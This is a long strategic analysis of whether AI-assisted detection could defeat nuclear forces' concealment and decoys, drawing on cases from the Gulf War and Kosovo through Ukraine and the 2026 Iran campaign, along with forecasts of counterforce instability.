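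NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, argued that the bombing had worked by keeping Yugoslav forces in hiding. It did stop them from massing in the open, but their number in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing, and they continued to drive Albanians from their homes. Yugoslavia eventually withdrew, partly because of attacks on fixed targets elsewhere in the country, diplomatic pressure and the possibility of a ground invasion. It lost the war despite keeping most of its tanks, whereas a nuclear force achieves its aim in hiding if its weapons survive.

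### Patriot, and the time it takes to learn

The American Patriot system shot at the Scuds that Iraq managed to launch. Its radar and software had to pick out each warhead and predict its path, which proved unexpectedly hard. Iraq had lengthened the missiles to carry more fuel, which weakened them so much that they often broke up as they reentered the atmosphere. The warhead then fell among fragments that acted as accidental decoys.

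Fetter and Sankaran use this as a warning about AI. They write that Patriot needed eleven software modifications before it could work against these missiles, and that a nuclear conflict would leave no time for such changes. Their argument is sound, but according to *Certain Victory*, which they cite, Patriot needed the eleven improvements to stop ballistic missiles at all. Contractors who had arrived with the first batteries in August 1990 then refined the software further during the crisis so that it could better separate warheads from debris.

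Other faults appeared only in combat. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* explains that Patriots fired at phantom targets in the first week because their radars picked up signals from other American equipment. False alarms from the separate launch-warning system became less frequent after the first eight days, possibly because operators had improved their judgment or procedures.

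Patriot's worst fault was in its clock. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer stored one-tenth as a binary number that was slightly too small, so the error grew the longer the system ran. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a battery at Dhahran that had been running for more than 100 hours. Its clock was off by about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometer. The radar searched the wrong place for the incoming missile and did not track it, and the missile hit the barracks.

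Israeli crews had already noticed the problem after eight hours of continuous operation. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that a first software update did not fully solve it and that American crews did not learn how urgent the next one was. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack. The workaround, restarting the computer every few hours, was simple enough to explain in one sentence.

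Nobody knows how much the other changes helped. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements, though missing evidence doesn't prove that the rest failed. *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and an analysis of news video by two MIT scientists. Eight years later, with dozens of recorded engagements to study, experts still could not agree on whether Patriot had worked, so a seeker would be unlikely to assess its own results reliably in the middle of an attack.

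The time that each side needed to adapt varied enormously:

| Contest | What changed | Who adapted | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy fires | From the Coventry raid to the first decoy | Hider | Under 3 weeks |
| Metal foil | From its first use to night fighting without the blinded radars | Seeker | 1 month |
| Metal foil | From the new German radar to foil that worked against it | Hider | 9 months |
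| Soviet submarines | From patrols off America to missiles that could be fired from home waters | Hider | 5 years |
| Soviet submarines | From Walker's first sales to submarines nearly as quiet as America's | Hider | More than 15 years |
| Iraqi Scuds | From the invasion of Kuwait to the dispersal of much of the force | Hider | 1 month |
| Patriot's clock | From the Israeli warning to corrected software at Dhahran | Seeker | 2 weeks |

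Changes in tactics took days or weeks, while new hardware took months or years. The Patriot software correction took two weeks, mostly because of testing, distribution and a failure to tell the crews how serious the fault was, although software should be among the quickest things to change. Modern networks could deliver an update in minutes, but in a first strike the missiles would already be in flight, and the attacker might not learn that it had missed a launcher until the launcher fired.

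A seeker cannot learn once a first strike has begun, but it may have had decades to learn beforehand. American crews practiced following Soviet submarines in peacetime, and they got immediate feedback because they knew when they had lost one. A seeker can learn in the same way from anything a nuclear force does every day, such as leaving port or driving between garrisons. The seeker's inability to adapt during the strike therefore protects only the measures that the hider saves for war, like Iraq's shorter launch drill. Those measures are also risky for the hider, because its crews may never have practiced them under realistic conditions.

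### How much the old cases can prove

Choosing different cases would make hiding look much worse. German submarines in the Second World War depended on concealment, but in May 1943 Germany lost 41 of them and withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. Allied aircraft had a new short-wave radar that the submarines' warning receivers could not detect, and British codebreakers were reading many of their orders. The German navy investigated its losses several times and kept concluding that its codes were safe. It responded to the losses by developing a submarine that could stay underwater for days, but the new submarine arrived too late to matter.

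The comparison with missile submarines is imperfect because the German boats had to report by radio and approach their targets. Still, the German and Soviet navies both misjudged how much the enemy could detect, even though each had good reasons for believing it was safe, and that should worry anyone trying to hide.

Secrecy distorts the historical record of both seekers and hiders. A navy that can follow enemy submarines has good reason to keep that secret, and Britain did not officially acknowledge its codebreaking until the 1970s. Published history therefore probably understates what seekers have achieved in peacetime. In wartime, seekers tend to overstate their success, as they did in Iraq and Kosovo. Hiders also keep their best methods secret, so a disguise that has never failed may be missing from the record.

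Technology is the most obvious reason for caution about applying these earlier cases. Before the wars in Ukraine and Iran, the side doing the searching had never had modern machine learning in a major contest of this kind. Bracken argues that Cold War satellites passed over only intermittently and agents rarely reported, while many kinds of sensor now make frequent contact with targets. On this view, the failures of 1991 show the limits of a kind of reconnaissance that no longer exists.

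The Scud hunt partly supports Bracken. Analysts noticed vehicles disappearing from Iraqi bases in August 1990, but they reported the changes one at a time, and planners did not recognize a general dispersal. Software that compared every base with its own history could well have recognized it. Better image recognition would also have helped pilots who had only a few minutes to pick out a launcher on a grainy infrared display. But neither would have found a launcher inside a culvert or intercepted an order carried by messenger. It is also unclear whether software analyzing aircraft sensor data could have exposed the decoys that fooled inspectors 25 yards away. AI would probably have helped the coalition most in August 1990, before the launchers had dispersed. A country expecting such a search would have reason to disperse earlier or make its normal routine harder to read.

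## Evidence from Ukraine and Iran

The wars in Ukraine and Iran provide the best available evidence because the side searching for targets has had machine learning, which nobody had in Iraq or Kosovo. The evidence is hard to interpret, however, because outsiders rarely learn why a decoy drew fire. A drone's software may have selected the decoy as a target, an operator may have chosen it on a screen, or a crew may have suspected it was false but fired anyway because letting a real target escape was too dangerous. All three waste ammunition, but only a software error bears directly on whether deception can defeat automated sensor fusion.

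### Dummy launchers, inflatable jets and mannequins

Russian troops have been placing dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that they camouflage much better, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog mobile launcher and published the footage. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the weapon responsible and may see the dummy first. The brigade also described a damaged tank that Russian troops had disguised as the one firing. The working tank was in a better-camouflaged shelter nearby.

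Both decoys were meant to fool people. A hurried operator sees a plausible target and stops looking. Nobody knows how often this works, because the dummy was reported only after the brigade had recognized it as fake. A recognized dummy is also a clue, since the real weapon is often close by. Russian troops could remove that clue by placing some dummies where they have nothing to protect.

*From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Russia is buying inflatable tanks and fighter jets from Chinese factories for a few hundred dollars, and that a Russian strike destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16. The weapon used in the strike almost certainly cost more than the inflatables do. It is unclear whether software or a person identified the target, or whether Russian commanders doubted it was real but thought a possible F-16 was worth a missile. According to the article, the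 inflatables can fool more than human eyes, which suggests that they imitate heat or a radar echo as well as shape. At a few hundred dollars, they are unlikely to imitate a vehicle's movements.

A third Russian decoy may be meant to deceive software. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes footage that the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published in November 2026, showing mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine. The mannequins imitate the mobile teams that shoot down Ukrainian drones. The channel's analysts think Russia is probably trying to deceive drones that use AI to find and attack targets by themselves.

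That is a guess about Russia's purpose, and no one has reported a drone attacking a mannequin. Ukrainian drone units had been striking these teams since at least May, so Russia had reason to put out mannequins even if human pilots chose every target. Footage of a hit would not show whether a pilot or software had selected the mannequin, unless the drone's owner revealed it. Mannequins give off no body heat, so they should work poorly against a thermal camera at night unless someone warms them.

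### A false call for help

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives the clearest account of a successful deception. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. On the night of January 5, 2025, Ukrainian commanders did not know who held a trench that their men were due to occupy the next day, but they knew that Russian troops were listening to their radio. Maurin therefore posed as a soldier in the trench and radioed for help.

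About two minutes after the call, the thermal camera on a Ukrainian drone showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and checking the trench. The Ukrainians then knew that the Russians held the trench. They later used the same trick to pretend to hold ground while they evacuated survivors elsewhere.

In this case, unlike the others, a known lie was followed within minutes by a visible reaction. The lie fooled people, and software had no known part in it on either side. The case also shows that deception can help the searching side, because the false call made hidden soldiers reveal themselves. A side searching for missile launchers could try a similar false order or alarm, though in a nuclear crisis that might provoke the launch it was meant to prevent.

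Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain from sensor to decision, but calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Even a decoy that the software rejects might use up analysts' attention or computing capacity, but Maurin calls this a hypothesis too. This caution is more believable because Maurin runs a company that develops decoys and would profit if they fooled classifiers. Maurin expects that a new decoy might work at first, but that software trained on confirmed examples will then recognize it. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, also predicts that faster adaptation will be one of the main influences on deception.

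### Drones that carry no warhead

Since 2024, Russia has sent large numbers of unarmed drones into Ukraine alongside its armed Shahed drones. The main types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back toward their source, so a small, light drone produces an echo similar to a Shahed's. Maurin cites media reports that these decoys made up 50% of the drones in Russian swarms. The Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, has put the share at about 40%.

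These unarmed drones are meant to exhaust Ukraine's interceptors, not to hide the armed drones beside them, which are just as visible on radar. If 500 drones arrive, 40% of them unarmed, and the defenders can't tell them apart, they have to stop all 500 instead of only the 300 armed ones, which takes two-thirds more interceptors. If half are unarmed, it takes twice as many.

Unarmed drones can work without fooling the defenders, who may know exactly what share of the drones is harmless but still have to fire at each one because they don't know which are armed. A seeker that can't distinguish 100 launchers from 400 decoys has the same problem. The clear result is that defenders use up ammunition, since nobody has published how often Ukrainian radar software labels an unarmed drone as a Shahed.

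Ukraine has reduced the cost of stopping decoys, although seekers still can't recognize them. According to Maurin, the decoys cost less than $10,000, while Western surface-to-air missiles cost from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Russia therefore spends far less than Ukraine when one of these missiles is fired at a decoy. But Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so if one Sting stops one $10,000 decoy, Ukraine spends a quarter as much as Russia. A decoy's value therefore depends on the cost of the weapon used against it. Ukraine also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defenses.

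### The search for Iran's launchers

Iran comes closer than Ukraine to testing the main question, because the United States and Israel spent weeks hunting several hundred mobile missile launchers with modern sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Israel attacked Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and the United States and Israel began a larger campaign on February 28, 2026. A ceasefire interrupted that campaign in April, but American strikes later resumed.

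Israel had sources of information other than sensors in 2025. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes an operation by the Israeli air force, military intelligence and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. An agent who reports where a launcher is parked can help the side looking for it more than another satellite would, and nobody outside those services can tell whether agents or sensors contributed more.

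Iran had eight months between the campaigns to recover. Granados and Breeden (2026) analyzed satellite images shortly before the second campaign and found that Iran had quickly repaired several damaged missile sites but had done only limited work on its main nuclear sites. Iran also had warning, since the United States was visibly gathering forces nearby.

The American campaign made heavy use of Maven, the targeting platform described earlier. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by April 6, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East.

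Those totals show how fast the system worked but little about the search for launchers, because they include headquarters, air defenses and many other targets. Israel estimated that Iran had only 470 ballistic missile launchers. No public account separates the launchers that software found from those that analysts, pilots or spies found, or those that were detected because they fired.

Officials announced or leaked the following estimates of the damage during 2026.

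| Date | Whose estimate | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Israel | About 60% of 470 destroyed or disabled | – |
| Late March | US intelligence | – | A third certainly destroyed, another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | – |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational | – |
| Mid-April | US and Israeli officials | More than half destroyed or blocked underground | Reduced by about half |
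| May | US intelligence | About 70% still in service | About 70% of the pre-war stock |
| November | US intelligence | – | 1,500–2,500 |

The two early-April estimates differ largely because the governments counted differently. CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* reports that the American figure may include launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed, which Israel leaves out. If both governments started from the 470 launchers in Israel's March claim, reported in *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran’s missile launchers still intact*, about 120 to 140 launchers were buried.

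Israel's method suits a commander who wants to stop tonight's missiles, because a buried launcher can't fire. But Iran may dig the launcher out next week, so the American method is more useful for judging whether a force can still retaliate later, an ability on which nuclear deterrence depends.

The May estimate of 70% is harder to explain. It comes from a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* cites a Washington Post report that put the surviving launchers at 75%. Iran dug launchers out during the ceasefire, but this can't account for the rise from 50% to 70% (94 of 470 launchers) if the April figure already included buried launchers. In that case, either Iran repaired or acquired launchers in a few weeks, or the United States had counted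 some surviving launchers as destroyed. Given how far the attackers overcounted in Iraq and Kosovo, the second explanation is at least as likely.

The most favorable account of the hunt for Iran's launchers is *Iran's missile firepower has almost run out*, from JINSA, a Washington institute that supports close military ties between the United States and Israel. JINSA estimates that Iran lost about 75% of its launchers, at a faster rate than in 2025. Iran had far more missiles than launchers, so these losses limited how many missiles it could fire each day. Each launch also gave the attackers another chance to find the launcher, and Iran began firing fewer missiles at a time and waiting longer between attacks.

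The hunt probably suppressed Iran's fire. The Pentagon said that by March 19, ballistic missile attacks on US forces had fallen by 90%. But as in the 1991 missile hunt, a drop in launches doesn't show how many launchers Iran had lost, because it might have been saving its weapons. Iran still fired 15 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on March 26.

### How many missiles were there to begin with?

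The missile estimates have a more basic problem, because nobody outside Iran is sure how many missiles it had. In *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed*, Reuters reporters Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) write that Israel's military put the pre-war total at 2,500, while some analysts put it at about 6,000. One of their sources said part of the difficulty was the number of missiles in underground bunkers before the war.

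In November, US intelligence put Iran's stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. US officials had low confidence in this range. Ben Ari (2026), in the Hebrew ynet article *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"*, adds that Israel's estimate is similar and that even 1,500 missiles would be more than half of the pre-war stock.

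That comparison works only if Iran started with fewer than 3,000 missiles. If it started with 6,000, the November range is 25% to 42% of the original. An earlier leak points to a higher starting number. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence*, also relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported in April that Iran still had "thousands" of missiles after losing about half. Taken literally, that means at least 2,000 remained, so Iran started with about 4,000 or more. The percentages from different months may therefore be based on different totals, so they are not reliable evidence of a trend.

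The November figure also isn't a count of surviving missiles. Ben Ari reports that Iran has been rebuilding its stock, more slowly than before the war and mainly from parts stored in advance. A Western official quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* claimed that Russia has also supplied missiles. The White House rejects the officials' assessment and maintains that the campaign destroyed Iran's missiles and factories.

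### Tunnels, repairs and decoys

Iran's missiles and launchers survived for several reasons, and most of them had little to do with fooling sensors.

| Reason for survival | Evidence | Was it a failure of detection? |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels and caves | Officials call them a primary reason | Partly: attackers knew many of the sites, but not always what was inside |
| Repair and digging out | Iran reopened some bunkers within hours | No |
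| Moving after firing | Officials say launchers were hard to track | Yes |
| Decoys | Officials are unsure how many real launchers they hit | Yes, but of unknown size |
| New production and imports | Stored parts and reported Russian supplies | No |
| Low priority | The air campaign did not focus on coastal missiles | No |

Tunnels protected launchers even when the attackers knew where the tunnels were. Nicole Grajewski, an expert on Iran's missile forces whom Stewart and colleagues interviewed, pointed out that Iran kept firing from the Bid Kaneh base after heavy bombing. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea or China, so it tried to seal many entrances instead of destroying the sites, with mixed results. By May, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile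 facilities.

In these cases, the attackers failed to destroy sites they had already located, and better sensor fusion would not have given them more bombs. But the tunnels also hid their contents from satellites, which could photograph an entrance but not the launchers behind it, so the attackers could know every entrance without knowing where the launchers were.

The search itself failed most clearly against mobile launchers. Two of Britzky and colleagues' sources said that Iran had succeeded in firing its launchers and then moving them, which made them difficult to track. A launch could reveal a launcher's position for a few minutes, but that didn't guarantee that the searching force could follow it to its next shelter. How often the sensors lost a launcher remains secret.

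Three news reports on Iran's decoys count as only one source, because they all summarize the same New York Times article. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026) and *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck* report that decoys left the United States unsure how many real launchers it had destroyed. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* goes further and reports that many of the targets probably contained dummies, but none of the three gives a number.

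Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, makes a similar claim in *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), which examined footage of American strikes in July and concluded that they hit empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Iran wants people to believe the strikes failed, and crates and boats are not launchers in any case. Showing the wreckage of decoy launchers would be more convincing, but it would also reveal to the attackers how Iran makes them.

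Decoys probably confused the people who assessed the damage, since American officials admit they are uncertain. We don't know whether decoys also fooled the software or analysts who chose the targets. An attacker might recognize an object as a possible decoy, bomb it anyway, and afterward be unable to tell what it had hit. Iran would then have made the attacker use up a bomb and made the American count less reliable, without having fooled the software or analysts.

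### The school at Minab

A targeting system can make a terrible mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive it. During the 2026 war, a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

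Palantir, which supplies Maven, maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

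The three reported causes are compatible. An old record may have identified the site as a military target, software may have passed the record on, and people may have dismissed the warnings. No public evidence shows that a classifier labeled a current picture of a school as a missile site. The strike is therefore strong evidence that a false positive can get through the whole process, including human review, but weak evidence about how well AI recognizes objects.

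Outdated data is particularly dangerous in a fused system because several databases may have copied the same old entry, just as several tracking sites repeated the phantom tanker's signal. New images can correct the entry only if someone requests them and compares them with the record. For illustration, if one in a thousand of the 13,000 targets had relied on a similarly outdated record, the campaign would have included 13 of these errors.

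The speed of the campaign could make checking harder, but the average of one target every 86 seconds exaggerates the pressure. If 100 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 2.4 hours per target. Planners also normally prepare many targets before a war starts. Nobody has published how long anyone spent checking Minab.

Outdated data would more often lead an attacker to an empty place in a search for mobile launchers, because a launcher's recorded position can be wrong within minutes, while a building's use may stay the same for years. An attacker relying on an old position would waste a weapon and leave the launcher intact, even without any deception by the hider.

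### How a disarming nuclear strike would differ

Even the best results claimed in Iran would be disastrous for an attacker attempting a first strike on a nuclear force. JINSA estimated that Iran lost 75% of its launchers, which would leave about 118 of the 470. The lower end of Israel's April estimate is 94 remaining. If an attacker did equally well against 100 nuclear launchers, 20 to 25 would survive.

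Speaking in March about ships in the Strait of Hormuz, President Trump said that destroying 99% of Iran's missiles would not be enough, because "1% is unacceptable" when a single missile can hit a ship worth a billion dollars. A campaign against nuclear missiles would be even more demanding, because a single one can destroy a city.

The United States and Israel also had more than a month to reach those results. They could attack a site, watch Iran dig it out and attack it again, or wait for a launcher to fire and learn from its behavior. A disarming nuclear strike would allow none of this. Even after four weeks of bombing Iran, a senior US official told Stewart and colleagues, "I don't know if we'll ever have an accurate number."

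Iran's launchers also had to keep leaving their shelters because Iran was using them to fight. Nuclear launchers can stay hidden throughout a conventional war and need to fire only once. But they have to be hidden before the attack begins. Visible American preparations gave Iran weeks to move its launchers, and a nuclear force caught in its garrisons by a surprise attack could do much worse.

An attacker using nuclear weapons would avoid some of the obstacles that the attackers met in Iran. It would not have to ration bunker-busting bombs in the same way, and a warhead could wreck a launcher even if the attacker knew only its approximate position. The success of Iran's tunnels against conventional bombs is therefore weaker evidence of a nuclear state's safety than it might appear, especially if the attacker knows where all the entrances are.

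Launchers would be harder to find and destroy in Russia or China than in Iran because an attacker would have less access to the airspace. Over Iran, American and Israeli aircraft could stay near suspected launch areas and strike quickly. Russian or Chinese air defenses would keep most drones and aircraft away, at least at first, so the attacker would depend much more on satellites and on missiles that take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. North Korea is smaller and has weaker air defenses and fewer launchers, so the Iranian campaign is a more worrying precedent for its nuclear force than for Russia's or China's.

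## What this means for forecasts of nuclear instability

Forecasts that AI will undo nuclear deterrence combine five claims. The first is that AI will find nearly all of a rival's hidden forces, and the second is that the rival's countermeasures will fail or come too late. The third is that the attacker's weapons will arrive before the rival's launchers and submarines have moved. The fourth is that the attacker's leaders will trust their information enough to order a strike. The fifth is that states that fear such a strike will build more weapons or use the ones they have early.

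A disarming strike is possible only if the attacker can find the forces, overcome the countermeasures, strike in time and trust its own information, so the defender only has to prevent one of these. But a state can fear such a strike even if the attacker can do none of these things. If it wrongly believes its launchers are exposed, it may take the same risks as a state whose launchers are.

| Premise | What decoys and concealment can do about it | Evidence so far |
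|---|---|---|
| AI finds nearly all the hidden forces | Add false targets, make launchers look ordinary, keep crews off the air | Plausible for garrisons and narrow straits, not shown for dispersed launchers or the open ocean |
| Countermeasures fail or come too late | Measures kept for wartime leave the seeker nothing to train on | History has examples of both success and failure |
| Weapons arrive in time | Little, except that false targets use up warheads | Difficult against moving launchers, much easier against garrisons |
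| Leaders trust the result | Create doubt about what the seeker has missed | No leader has faced this choice with modern AI |
| Fear causes arms racing or early use | Can reassure the hider but alarm its rival | Cold War fears of new technology helped cause arms races |

The chances of the steps toward a disarming strike could rise together, so multiplying them as if they were independent could underestimate the risk. Four independent steps with even chances would all succeed about 6% of the time. But AI that could pick out launchers would probably also speed up the planning of strikes, and leaders would trust it more if it had already worked in a conventional war.

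### An era of counterforce or of deception?

Lieber and Press have made the best-known case that nuclear forces are losing their protection, summarized in the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). States have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and owning many of them. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. Lieber and Press estimate that the chance had risen to about 90% by 2017. If warheads fail independently, aiming two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 missiles in 1985 and about two in 2017. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves fewer targets.

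If Lieber and Press are right about silos, decoys and concealment matter more than they used to, because a state that can't rely on hardened silos to protect its weapons has to hide them. They were more cautious about hidden forces, writing in their brief that finding mobile forces was still a major challenge and that states could still deploy nuclear weapons in ways that protect them. They expected weaker states to struggle most.

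They contrasted the failed Scud hunt of 1991 with the better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors that the United States has acquired since. The 2026 war in Iran partly supports their argument. In 1991, investigators could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher, whereas estimates of Iran's losses range from about a quarter of its launchers to about three-quarters. That is a large improvement but still far short of what a disarming strike needs. Earlier forecasts of this kind were premature. Lin recalls that in 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, the head of the US Air Force, expected that it would be possible to track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth" within the first quarter of the new century. American forces were still losing track of Iranian trucks in the spring of 2026, after that period had ended.

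Geist expects the opposite of Lieber and Press. According to Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist sees AI as a possible "fog of war machine" that would improve deception more than detection, allowing deterrence to hold. The best argument for this view is that AI would increase the advantage the hider already has from knowing its own forces. The hider could use AI to run thousands of simulated searches and choose the plan that leaves the searcher most confused. Geist's argument about the limits of computing also supports this view.

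The record doesn't support such a general conclusion. Printed patterns meant to fool overhead cameras mostly failed outdoors, and the German and Soviet navies both believed their submarines were much better hidden than they were. In Iran, tunnels and repairs probably saved more launchers than decoys did. Deception seems to work best when the hider copies something common, such as a freight truck, or needs a trick to work only once.

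Fetter and Sankaran take a position between these two. They judge that "technologically mature and determined adversaries" can offset threats to their nuclear forces, and that no state is likely to gain a lasting advantage over an advanced rival. New technology also helps the hider in ways that don't involve deception. A constellation of 30,000 small communication satellites would put about two dozen high above the horizon anywhere on Earth, and an enemy would struggle to destroy enough of them to cut off a dispersed launcher. Crews could then receive orders more reliably while keeping radio silence.

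This seems the best reading of the evidence, but it has two important limits. It does not cover poor states, or rich ones that fail to notice the danger. And a state could use an advantage even if it didn't last. Kallenborn warned in 2019 that AI only has to help open a brief window of opportunity, and that even the possibility of one is destabilizing because neither side would know in a crisis whether it was open.

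### Would a president believe it?

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that leaders would use such a window. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Lalwani imagines a president being told that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had overcome every countermeasure, although nobody could have tested it under real conditions. Winter-Levy adds that acting on that claim would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons.

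They also point out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly for ethical and political reasons. This is a weak precedent, since the early American arsenal was small and could not have guaranteed a quick victory. Their argument about testing is better because it applies to submarines, launchers and command networks, and more computing power doesn't weaken it.

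However, people often trust machines too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to friendly fire.

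Horowitz expects people to overestimate a military technology at first, trust it too little after it fails, and finally learn from experience what it can do. Trust in a disarming strike may never reach that last stage, because nobody gains experience of one. Leaders would have to base their confidence on conventional wars, where missing a fifth of the targets may still count as a major success.

Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute about whether an attacker needs to find every nuclear weapon. Most academic theorists hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The US government has long preferred "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, seeing through decoys is worthwhile even if some launchers will always escape detection.

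A rough calculation shows how the number of surviving launchers could affect a decision to strike first in a crisis. In the earlier example, the seeker found 81 of 100 launchers, so a first strike that destroyed all 81 would leave 19 missiles to hit the attacker. If the attacker waited and the rival fired first, all 100 would hit. A leader who cared only about the expected number of hits would strike first if the chance of a rival attack seemed higher than 19%. If better camouflage let 58 launchers survive, the same leader would strike first only if that chance seemed higher than 58%.

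Few leaders would reason so mechanically. Striking first makes retaliation almost certain, whereas waiting may avoid nuclear war. But the calculation shows that decoys can make early use less attractive even when nobody believes a perfect first strike is possible. The rival can do the same calculation, and will be more willing to fire early if it thinks only 19 of its missiles would survive.

### What a large AI lead could change

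So far, the hider and seeker have had roughly similar technology. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large gap in AI would change the outcome. The argument starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset the other's spending. Suppose a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the attacker does.

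Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then build surveillance satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors all at once, while its rival still paid the old price for each new silo, submarine or decoy.

The assumption that AI can do the engineering is reasonable. AI already does much of the writing of software and has made discoveries in mathematics and physics. The tenfold saving is less certain. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and making and delivering the product 31–51%. If AI did all the research and administration for free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving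 would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

That could happen for satellites, because much of the price of their parts pays for design and testing. A star tracker, the sensor a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. That seems less likely for nuclear warheads, because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium and specialized factories.

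A tenfold drop in satellite costs would make extensive radar surveillance easily affordable for a superpower. Fetter and Sankaran report that, with the Congressional Budget Office's 2007 designs, observing an area 75% of the time would take 88 radar satellites at one-meter resolution and 300 at a tenth of a meter. At about $1 billion per satellite, those constellations would have cost $88 billion and $300 billion. At a tenth of that price, they would cost about $9 billion and $30 billion.

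Cheaper weapons would also reduce the cost advantage of decoys. In the earlier example, a delivered warhead cost $20 million, and each dollar spent on decoys cost the seeker $12 in barrages. If the warhead cost $2 million, each dollar of decoys would cost the seeker only $1.20. If the seeker could also locate objects well enough to need only one warhead for each, that would fall to 10 cents. A state that relied on buying decoys could therefore lose to a rival with a large AI lead, provided that the lead made warheads cheaper too.

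A launcher disguised as a truck depends much less on this ratio, because the hider doesn't have to pay for the lookalikes. But the launcher has to match them in everything the seeker can measure, so an AI lead could matter more than cheap hardware. A much better system might detect a difference in the existing data that no human analyst had thought to check, such as the way a disguised launcher takes corners. A hider whose own AI was years behind would probably not find the flaw first.

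#### What the hider knows

The hider still has advantages that the leading state can't simply buy, including knowledge of its own forces. Lin argues that it would be absurd to expect a nuclear state to do nothing while its forces became vulnerable. An older AI model is good enough to plan routes or generate false radio traffic, and many countermeasures need no AI, such as the nets over roads, decoys and faster trucks that Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention. Doubling a launcher's speed from 10 to 20 meters per second quadruples the area where it could be half an hour later, from about 1,000 to about 4,000 square kilometers.

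These advantages last only as long as the hider can keep secrets. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command systems, and suggests that an attacker might also break into the systems a state uses to track its own submarines. An attacker who stole a missile unit's schedule would not need satellites to tell its trucks apart. Such theft may be the most serious danger to a force that depends on deception, because somebody on the hider's side always has to know which targets are real. But the hider could plant false schedules, and an attacker couldn't easily check a stolen one without looking for the launchers.

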